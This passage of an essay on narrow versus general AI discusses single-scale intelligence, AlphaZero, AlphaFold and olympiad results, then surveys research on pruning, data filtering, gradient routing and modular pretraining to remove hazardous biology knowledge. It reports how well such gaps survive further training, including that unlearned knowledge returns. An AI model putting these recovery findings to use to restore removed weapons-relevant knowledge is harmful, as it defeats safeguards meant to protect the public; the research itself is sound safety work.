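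People's abilities are uneven in the same way. Nearly everyone finds it much easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, even though the multiplication is trivial for a computer. People seldom think of this as a gap in human intelligence, because everyone they know has it too.

The kiwi problem also illustrates how a model can get a good total across a benchmark's hundreds of questions while failing on slight variations of the ones it got right. Scores on different benchmarks can therefore correlate well even if they all overstate what the models can reliably do. Developers may fix a particular failure soon after it becomes known, but the fix doesn't help anyone predict where the next one will be.

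### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to put intelligence on one scale at all. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments in which it works. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list and weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different answer. They think using humans as the standard only hides the problem. When we judge intelligence, we tend to leave out seeing and grasping objects, which are very hard to build into machines, and people stopped treating chess as a mark of high intelligence once computers had mastered it.

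A defender of the single scale can reply that the weights hardly matter if the abilities are strongly correlated. If the same people do best at everything, any reasonable formula will rank them in much the same order, and the studies of different IQ test batteries found roughly this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly accept the point, since they say a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. Carroll's data count against that view, at least for the skills that mental tests measure.

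Their argument works much better for comparisons between different kinds of system. Whether a chess engine ranks above a chatbot depends on how much chess should count, and no fact about either system determines that. A single score may be good enough to rank language models on text benchmarks, or people on IQ tests, but there is no reason to expect it to work for a group that includes people, chatbots and chess engines.

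Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems" also depends on rejecting the single scale. She uses *strict AGI* for a system that behaves like a normal person on ordinary mental tasks, and she argues that AI may never pass through that stage, though many people expect it to come between narrow and superhuman AI. Today's chatbots would have to get worse at their strongest skills to qualify. She warns that anyone who waits for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is close could be caught off guard.

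Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a system may have strange weaknesses and still be very capable. If intelligence were a single quantity, one absurd mistake might show that a system had very little of it. Image-recognition networks sometimes make mistakes that no person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken these as proof that the networks understand nothing. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks fooled by altered images were responding consistently to real features that people can't see. An absurd answer to an easy question is therefore poor evidence that a model is narrow enough to be safe.

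## A whole human life and a chosen training set

Shared training data may explain much of why language models' abilities rise and fall together. People also have a common upbringing that covers far more than text. Whatever they later specialise in, they have had a body, adults who looked after them, a first language and years of ordinary experience with objects and other people. A developer can train a network without any of these.

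Because of this difference in life history, humans have never provided a test of truly narrow training. Testing whether someone could master chess without language would mean raising a child on chess and nothing else. That would be monstrous, and it wouldn't work, because a baby needs carers to survive and learns a great deal from them even when they aren't trying to teach it. Savants don't provide the test either, since they also grew up among people.

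So every chess master knowing a language is very weak evidence that chess requires language, because we would expect to see the same thing if it didn't. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Three daughters raised for chess

The Hungarian teacher László Polgár came closer than most parents to running the experiment. He and his wife Klara read about the childhoods of eminent people, concluded that geniuses specialise very early, and decided to raise their children to be geniuses. In *Raise a Genius!* (1989), he says that their daughters Zsuzsa, Zsófia and Judit played chess for five or six hours a day from the age of four or five. Tabachnick's *The Polgar Sisters and American Education* (1990) reports that members of the Hungarian chess team taught them and that every book and picture in the family's flat related to chess. All three achieved grandmaster-level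 results in their teens. Judit later rose to eighth in the world rankings, and Zsuzsa became women's world champion.

Five or six hours a day is a lot for a small child, but it is less than half of the child's waking time. The girls went to a Russian-language kindergarten and spoke both Russian and Hungarian fluently at five. They stayed out of school but took the required examinations. By the time of her father's book, Zsuzsa spoke seven or eight foreign languages, wrote articles and books, swam and played table tennis. In the timetable Polgár sketched for an imagined school for geniuses, only four of the nine daily hours go to the specialist subject. The rest go to a foreign language, general studies, computing, ethics and psychology, and gymnastics, with time set aside for telling jokes.

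Polgár denied that early specialisation makes people narrow, for two reasons. He thought that developing an ability in any field makes a person better at learning others, but the studies of chess and music lessons give little support to this. He also thought that a specialism brings other activities with it. A future programmer has to learn mathematics and foreign languages, and will probably travel and meet eminent people. This second reason is more convincing, and it suggests that even a very determined parent could not produce a truly narrow person. A girl who plays in chess tournaments abroad has to deal with airports, journalists and opponents who speak other languages, none of which a chess program has to handle.

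The case has obvious weaknesses as evidence about talent. Nobody raised a comparison group, and Tabachnick suggests that the sisters may have inherited exceptional ability from clever parents. Polgár says that raising them in three different fields, announced beforehand, would have been more persuasive, but he couldn't afford three sets of tutors. The sisters also reached different levels, as Zsófia became an international master, one title below grandmaster. But for narrow AI, it hardly matters whether their success came from genes or practice. They had broad lives in either case, so their case can't show whether someone could have become a grandmaster without a broad life.

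### A network trained only on a board game

DeepMind's AlphaZero did not have a human life to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned. A neural network that starts with random weights receives a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The program then simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that look good and that it hasn't yet explored much. It chooses each move this way, for both sides, until the game ends.

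Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction of it. The vector p contains the network's move probabilities, and π contains the probabilities from the search. The last term discourages very large weights. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training moves p towards π, and the better network then improves the next search. The program can therefore improve without seeing any human games.

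| Game | Practice games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

Someone who played six one-hour games of chess a day would need about 20,000 years to play 44 million. DeepMind's AlphaZero played that many in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

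AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve openings that people play most often. It could not have learned them from human players, so the resemblance must come from the structure of chess itself. Findings with that kind of explanation should carry over between people and machines.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-player can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, which used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But each trained network is narrower than the name "AlphaZero" suggests, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

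People still supplied a few things: the exact rules, network inputs matched to the grid of the board, an amount of random exploration based on the typical number of legal moves, and a maximum length for games of chess and shogi. The rules were by far the most valuable, because they let the program work out exactly what follows from any move and so generate unlimited practice for itself. We have no comparable rules for what a new drug will do in a patient's body.

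AlphaZero showed, as human evidence could not, that a system can learn to play chess at a superhuman level without language, sight, social life or any of a grandmaster's other knowledge.

### AlphaFold and the people behind it

DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how far a system can get in a domain without an exact rulebook. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physics governs the folding, but simulating it in full takes far too much computing power for most proteins. AlphaFold instead learned to predict the shape from examples.

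Those examples came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, say that such experiments had covered around 100,000 unique proteins, each taking months to years of work. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gives just over 180,000 structures for more than 55,000 distinct proteins, so the totals depend on what counts as the same protein. Jumper and colleagues also used a trained version of AlphaFold to predict the structures of about 350,000 further sequences, kept the predictions it was most confident in, and trained a new network on those predictions together with the experimental structures.

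They also built a good deal of science into the network. For example, the distances between any three points must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two put together, so the network updates its information about pairs of amino acids in groups of three to help keep the distances consistent. It also compares each protein with related ones from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded shape. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, report that accuracy drops considerably without this evolutionary information. They also find evidence that AlphaFold learned something about the physics of folding, and that it mainly needs the related sequences to find the right region to search for a shape.

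In 2020, the organisers of the CASP14 contest tested AlphaFold on protein structures that scientists had recently solved but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Because the answers were secret, this is much stronger evidence of accuracy than a developer's own test.

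AlphaFold is so narrow that it can't read an article about proteins, but making it useful took many people with much broader abilities. Biologists grew the crystals and interpreted the measurements, and its designers knew which facts about geometry and evolution to build in. Christopher similarly needed linguists to teach him Epun. A system meant to invent a technology that doesn't exist yet, such as working nanomachines, may have no comparable archive of examples to learn from.

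Even so, AlphaZero and AlphaFold are better evidence for narrow AI than any savant. Both are learning systems that far surpass people at a difficult task and entirely lack abilities that every savant has to some degree.

### Broad pretraining as a shared upbringing

Unlike AlphaZero, general-purpose models start with a broad education. Developers pretrain them on an enormous and varied collection of text, then fine-tune them on something more specific. A model fine-tuned for mathematics has already learned from text about law, cooking and divorce, much as a mathematics student has already learned to talk and make friends.

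Human experts probably have broad abilities partly because they acquired them before they specialised. Fine-tuned language models also learn broadly before they specialise, but AlphaZero does not. The finding that experts remain broadly competent should therefore carry over better to a language model with extra training in chemistry than to a chess network. Such a language model, like a human chemist, is unlikely to know only chemistry.

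The comparison has limits because a language model may learn from text to describe falling off a bicycle without ever falling off one or learning to ride. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing abilities, whereas a doctoral student rarely loses basic abilities such as speech while specializing. Finding out how narrow a network can become when developers restrict its training from the start requires controlled experiments.

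In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that humans had evolved a fundamentally different way of thinking from chimpanzees, because the two species have very similar brains and separated fairly recently. He thought chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence but don't apply it to skills such as developing technology, largely because they lack a culture in which knowledge accumulates. AI systems, by contrast, would learn from human culture from the beginning.

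If Ngo is right, a lot of human breadth comes from what people learn from one another, and a model trained on human writing learns from much of the same material. Yudkowsky doesn't accept Ngo's account of how general intelligence arises. The human brain may also have already been unusual in some way that culture then built on. Either way, leaving human culture out of the training data looks like a more promising way to make a system narrow than hoping it will ignore most of what it is trained on.

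### Specialists and generalists on the same tasks

AlphaZero and AlphaFold show that narrow systems can be excellent, but not that they will stay ahead of general ones. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, provides one comparison. In 2024, DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers by the contest's rules. However, people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

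At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit, and the contest's coordinators marked its answers. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model that it described as general-purpose, with three former medallists marking the answers.

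The broader model overtook the more specialised system, but this was not a clean contest between general and narrow systems, because both had a mix of broad and specialised preparation. DeepMind had given its Gemini model extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. AlphaProof included a pretrained language model as well as a learning method based on AlphaZero's. The two years also had different problems, and the later models benefited from another year of research.

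OpenAI ran a closer comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave o1, a general reasoning model, further training in programming and designed a procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The procedure generated thousands of candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose which to submit. The system scored at about the 49th percentile in the live contest. It reached the gold-medal standard only when OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50.

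A newer general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems within the normal limit and without the hand-designed procedure. It had learned some checks on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one. OpenAI ran the test itself, after the contest, and has a commercial interest in general models. The tailored system was also built on a general model. So the result shows that a better general model can make hand-tailoring unnecessary, but not how a system trained only on programming would have done.

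Two results from January 2026 show how differently this can go in mathematics and biology. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, and Aristotle, a specialised proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, together solved a problem about factorials posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but mathematicians had to decide whether the formal statement captured what Erdős had meant, because his wording was unclear.

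DeepMind's AlphaGenome, published in *Nature*, is a specialised system that predicts how changes to a DNA sequence affect gene activity. It matched or beat the best existing models, which were also specialised, on nearly all of 26 tests. The developers ran these tests themselves, though other scientists reviewed the work for *Nature*.

General models seem to have the advantage when people have written a lot about how to do a task, as they have about mathematics and programming. Specialized models have done best when the important information is in measurements that few people write about, or when exact rules let a system generate its own practice. This is a rough pattern from a small number of cases, and it becomes harder to apply once a general model can run other software, including specialized models such as AlphaFold.

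### The argument for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. They think that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and in their view he seems good only because other people are worse. Elon Musk and DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these to learn more than a tiny fraction of possible tasks.

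Their main argument for specialists is that resources are limited, so a system that uses all its capacity for one task should do better at it than one that divides the same capacity among many. Training on several tasks can also cause *negative transfer*, where learning one task worsens performance on another. They cite AlphaFold as their example of a successful specialist, and doubt that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

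The paper also appeals to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes problems with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about share a lot of structure. For example, knowing algebra helps in both physics and economics. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, so we can't use the theorem to determine which effect will be larger in a given case.

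The point about limited resources is stronger, but it assumes that the specialist and the generalist have the same budget. Suppose a specialist learns twice as much mathematics per dollar, but a general model has ten times the budget because its developer can also sell it to lawyers and programmers. The general model may then be better at mathematics. This may be partly why general models overtook specialised systems in the mathematical and programming contests. The comparison at equal budgets would matter more if a government restricted general models, as Aguirre proposes.

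Another objection comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with it, but distinguish a system's built-in knowledge from its focus. Future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that system could still benefit from training only on proteins. AlphaZero supports the distinction, since it had almost no built-in chess strategy but trained only on chess.

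Even if they are right, their proposal would not produce the narrow AI that people want for safety. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would judge it by how fast it learns new skills. Such a system might know only about proteins but could become an expert in computer hacking within days, so for somebody worried about dangerous breadth, it is hardly better than a system that already knows everything.

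### Ngo's grand challenges

Ngo observed in 2021 that AI had solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding, with systems much less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this trend to continue until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove a famous conjecture before becoming dangerous, but he considered designing nanomachinery a different kind of problem.

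Part of this has held up well. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in mathematics and programming while still making mistakes that no competent adult would make. Anyone who thought these achievements would require everything a human mind can do was wrong, as people had been about chess.

The systems that won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad were general models that, unlike chess programs, could also write essays, translate and answer questions about medicine. They overtook AlphaProof, a dedicated theorem-prover, within a year of its nearly winning gold. Someone who looked only at chess, Go and proteins in 2021 might reasonably have predicted that a dedicated theorem-prover would win gold first. "Less general than expected" therefore covers two very different outcomes, and only chess, Go and proteins support the idea that a world-altering system might be good at one thing and little else.

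The list of grand challenges is also a biased sample. Researchers tend to choose challenges with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or predicting a structure that a laboratory can check. A clear measure also makes it easy to train a narrow system. Many of the tasks that would change the world have no such measure, so we may not learn much about them from success on the list.

Ngo also had a view about how generality develops, and it has held up better than the prediction one might draw from his examples. He thought that memorising patterns and being generally intelligent lie on a continuous spectrum. To hold more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and use some of them to infer others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. Ngo admitted that he had moved towards this view only after seeing GPT-3 and its predecessors.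 If it is correct, the same training that makes a language model good at mathematics also makes it broad, and a developer who wants only the mathematics has to change that training.

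## Experiments in making a network narrow

A developer who wants a language model that is good at mathematics but not at everything else can leave other subjects out of the training data, confine them to a removable part of the network, or train a general model and cut it down. Researchers have tried all three, mostly with small models. The results still bear on narrow AI much more directly than evidence from savants does.

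### A puzzle that networks could not learn by itself

The best AI systems for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) investigated whether a network sometimes needs broad training to acquire a narrow skill.

The experiments use a puzzle whose inputs are rows of ones and zeros. A few of the digits are switches that set which subtasks the network must do. Each subtask has its own fixed positions in the rest of the row, and the network must answer 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 if they contain an even number. The network is not told which positions belong to which subtask. If several switches are on, it must apply the same rule to all of their positions combined.

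Suppose the row after the switches is 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1, and there are three subtasks, A, B and C.

| Switches on | Positions that count | Ones in those positions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | All nine | 6 | 0 |

A quicker way to get the combined answer is to use the separate answers, which are 1, 0 and 1. They contain an even number of ones, so the combined answer is 0. A network that can already do A, B and C needs only this one short extra step to do them together.

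In the real experiment, 64 digits followed the switches, and each of the four subtasks depended on four positions, so the combined task depended on 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with different random starting weights, on a mixture of the four subtasks and the combined task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 had learned the combined task, most of them within about 200 million. Of another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples. These networks were trained on at least as many examples of the combined task as the successful ones, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failures.

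The combined task is hard because finding only some of the positions doesn't improve a network's answers. Even a network that has found 15 of the 16 does no better than chance, because the missing digit is as likely to be a one as a zero. Networks learn through small changes that slightly improve their answers, and on this task almost no small change does. The subtasks are much easier to find because there are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network has learned the subtasks, it only has to combine four answers.

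Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of units between input and output works out the four separate answers and the next layer combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two such layers learned the combined task more often than networks with one (27 of 40 against 19), and faster. But this explanation is probably incomplete, because the subtasks also helped the networks with one layer, which had no second layer to combine the answers.

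In the puzzle, a network without the component skills never begins to learn the combined skill. This effect is more drastic than in the mutualism equations, where a missing ability only leaves the others somewhat weaker.

The successful networks needed training on only four closely related subtasks. A developer who knew all the components of a scientific skill could presumably teach only those and leave out unrelated subjects such as Roman history. Nobody has a list of those components for science, and training on nearly everything is a crude way to make sure they are included.

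Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that in many domains developers can train a narrow model using only data from that domain. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a huge collection of text. AlphaZero likewise learned chess from chess alone. That may be partly because chess gives partial credit, since a slightly better player wins slightly more often.

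### Cutting down a general model

If some skills need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then prune it, permanently removing the parts that the desired skill doesn't use. This works well only if different skills use different parts.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two separate families of their puzzle, each with three subtasks and a combined task. They wanted to keep one combined task and remove the other. They switched off each unit in turn, measured how much performance on the wanted task dropped, and removed the units that mattered least. Performance on the wanted task soon fell, but a little retraining restored it. The retraining was too short to teach the task from scratch, so some of the mechanism for it must have survived the pruning.

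Pruning often left machinery for the unwanted task in place. When the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted task, a little retraining often restored some ability at the unwanted one. The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the tasks were, and in some networks pruning separated them cleanly.

The researchers then found a way to separate them more reliably. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted task while minimising this quantity:

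L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

L is the network's error on the wanted task. Each group g contains all the connection strengths θᵢ that belong to one unit, and λ sets how heavily the second term, a penalty on those strengths, counts. A unit with two connections of strength 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. The penalty pulls on a weak unit as hard as on a strong one, so a unit that contributes too little to the wanted task shrinks until it has almost no effect, and the surviving units take over whatever useful work it was doing. The formula for training AlphaZero also penalises connection strengths, but it squares them, so its pull towards zero fades as they shrink.

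After this training, the researchers could prune the network much more heavily and still keep the wanted task. They could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. In this toy network, then, the entanglement came from ordinary training, which does not favor keeping skills in separate places.

They also tried to make small networks that could recognise even handwritten digits but not odd ones. They compared pruning a general digit-recogniser with training a small network from scratch and with *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one's outputs. Pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods to produce a network of a given size that was 97% accurate. It could also reach that accuracy with smaller networks, whereas the other methods couldn't reliably do so with fewer than 25 units.

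In a more realistic test, Michaud and colleagues tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning made it much worse at predicting Python code, but further training on Python quickly recovered the lost performance, even after a large share of its units had been removed. Pruning and retraining without the penalty seemed more efficient here. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models did much better than small models that learned Python from scratch or by distillation from a larger Llama model. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also doesn't count the training that went into the general model.

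After moderate retraining, removing units at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. The method therefore gave no evidence of a distinct set of "Python neurons". Knowledge of Python was probably spread across many units, and enough of it remained after random pruning to give retraining a good starting point.

The researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python. The models were smaller, but they may not have been much narrower, and they may have kept knowledge unrelated to Python, such as Roman history. Tests on other subjects would matter more than any other measurement to someone who wants a narrow AI for safety. Because the method starts with a general model, even a perfect result would show only that a trained model can use Python without its other abilities, not that a model can learn Python without them.

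Michaud and colleagues set out two views of why these models are so general. A model may have learned a large collection of separate circuits, each for its own kind of task. If so, engineers should in principle be able to move the circuits they want into a small specialized model that is just as competent. Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything, in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be very hard to build.

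The random pruning result doesn't settle this, because circuits can have separate functions while sharing thousands of units. Christ and colleagues removed mathematics from language models, which is some evidence for separate circuits. A mixture also seems quite possible. A model could store its facts about Roman emperors separately from its facts about viruses and still use the same circuits to work through a long problem about either.

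### Leaving a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and used less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in for it. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a long list. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final stage of training, and the researchers restored those it rated harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

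A model's ignorance is hard to measure. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made stricter versions, including one in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and they showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and subjects other than biology.

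The usual alternative is *unlearning*, in which developers let a model learn a subject and then train it to suppress that knowledge. The knowledge can return after further training, even on unrelated text. When O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the models' scores on the missing subject did not rise.

A filter that drops whole documents also loses harmless material, such as the rest of a farming article that has only one sentence about vaccines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, a demanding test because the subjects are so close. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. One model's answer to a health question included the claim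 that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Biology scores fell slightly, with no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would after about 1/7,000 of the training computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. With both methods, the gap between filtered and ordinary models was wider in bigger models.

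That trend is encouraging for anyone who wants a large model with a deliberate gap in its knowledge, but Rathi and Radford warn that it might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a great deal from the few passages the filter misses. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from fragments of it quoted in English documents.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

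*Gradient routing* is a way to limit the damage when a filter misses something. Training makes a small correction to each of a network's connections after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues, describes how to block some of these corrections depending on what the text is about. If biology articles can change only one section of the network, developers can delete that section afterwards.

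Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of this for a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

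The experiment compared a model that had a section deleted with two models trained on filtered articles. One filter dropped only biology articles, and the other also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model with the deleted section was worse at biology than either filtered model, but it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the stricter filter.

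It could do this because the reserved part also absorbs much of the unlabelled material. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary network would from about one million. Once the reserved part knows some Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes that part, labelled or not. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

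In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model several removable modules. The main version, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one model provides 16 combinations of abilities. The results were close to those of separate models trained on filtered data, and the modular model needed a fifth as much training for the five combinations they compared. The results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, although they trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

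In their test on children's stories, a model that had read no stories about deadlines still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 65% of its training. Predicting a story about a deadline mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English, so leaving out the topic removes only what is specific to it. Roland and colleagues suspect that bigger models devote more of their training to these specifics, which would explain why the gap widens with size.

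All these methods must start before the model has learned anything. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead worked on finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The researchers copied the experts that hazardous text used more than ordinary text did, then trained the model further. Hazardous text could change only the copies and ordinary text only the originals, while the router learned to send each kind of text to its own set of experts. They then removed the copies and used a light round of unlearning to reduce the hazardous knowledge that remained.

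| Experiment | Parameters | Removed | Effect on everything else | How the gap held up under further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | No overall loss outside biology | Lasted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens on the missing subject |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slight loss in biology | Took 13 times as many tokens to close as after unlearning |
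| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation | Took 350 steps to close, against 50 after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Nearly as good as an ordinary model | Held up about as well as filtering on a small sample of about 0.5 million tokens |
| Jin and colleagues | About 35 billion | Biology relevant to weapons | Under 3 points on a broad test of knowledge | Score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% over 250 million tokens of ordinary training |

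We can't rank the methods by the last column, because the researchers measured durability in very different ways. But within each experiment, leaving knowledge out or confining it lasted much longer than unlearning. In Jin and colleagues' test, the best unlearned model recovered from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Their own figure of 42.8% may reflect very little knowledge, because it is on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores higher.

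None of these gaps is permanent. Roland and colleagues expect that even a model that had never encountered a subject would partly learn it if given enough additional data.

Each of these experiments also produced a model with broad knowledge and a gap in it, whereas a narrow AI would lack nearly all of that knowledge. The forum commenter who proposed withholding details of the physical world and human biology would leave out much more than virology or medicine. None of these experiments shows whether a model missing that much could still do useful science. As the puzzle with the switches suggests, it could fail if some of the missing material contained components of the skill that the developer wants.

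### Missing knowledge and missing ability

Someone who has never studied law lacks knowledge, and a few good books would help a lot. Christopher, the language savant, had a different problem with the signs for a book on a bed, because he had the information in front of him but couldn't use it.

Researchers can test for this difference in a machine by supplying the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well once they had these passages. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a passage about biology and answer questions on it. This could be useful to a company that controls access to its model, because it could let trusted users connect the model to a library on the missing subject.

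An ability such as planning would be much harder to filter out. Researchers have confined the abilities to read Spanish and to write Lisp, but Spanish and Lisp have their own words and symbols, which make the relevant text easy to label. Planning appears in recipes, chess columns, crime novels and the minutes of meetings. A filter that caught all of it would leave very little worth training on, and a model might still learn to plan from text that doesn't describe a plan.

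Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem even for medicine. Their filter detects tokens about medicine, but they want to remove tokens that make a model better at medicine, and these aren't always the same. Planning doesn't even have a clear subject for a filter to detect.

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering training data works less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Planning probably resembles toxicity in this respect, since a model can learn it from almost any kind of text.

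Confining planning to a removable module might work better than filtering, but researchers would still need a way to label planning. Roland and colleagues warn that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap substantially, no method may be able to separate them cleanly. None of these experiments tried to remove the ability to plan or to persuade people from a model while keeping it good at science.

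So the filtered models are much closer to Bensinger's clever person who never learned physics than to a system that lacks the machinery for learning it. That may be good enough for a chatbot that should not help users with weapons. It is less reassuring in an AI meant to invent a new technology, because that AI would have to be good at discovering things nobody has taught it.

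## Whether a narrow objective gives a narrow system

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, which they had to do in forests, deserts and ice ages, among predators, rivals and relatives. An AI developer chooses the reward as well as the training data, and can reward a single measurable result, as DeepMind did when it rewarded AlphaZero only for winning. But a system trained for one thing may still be able to do other things.

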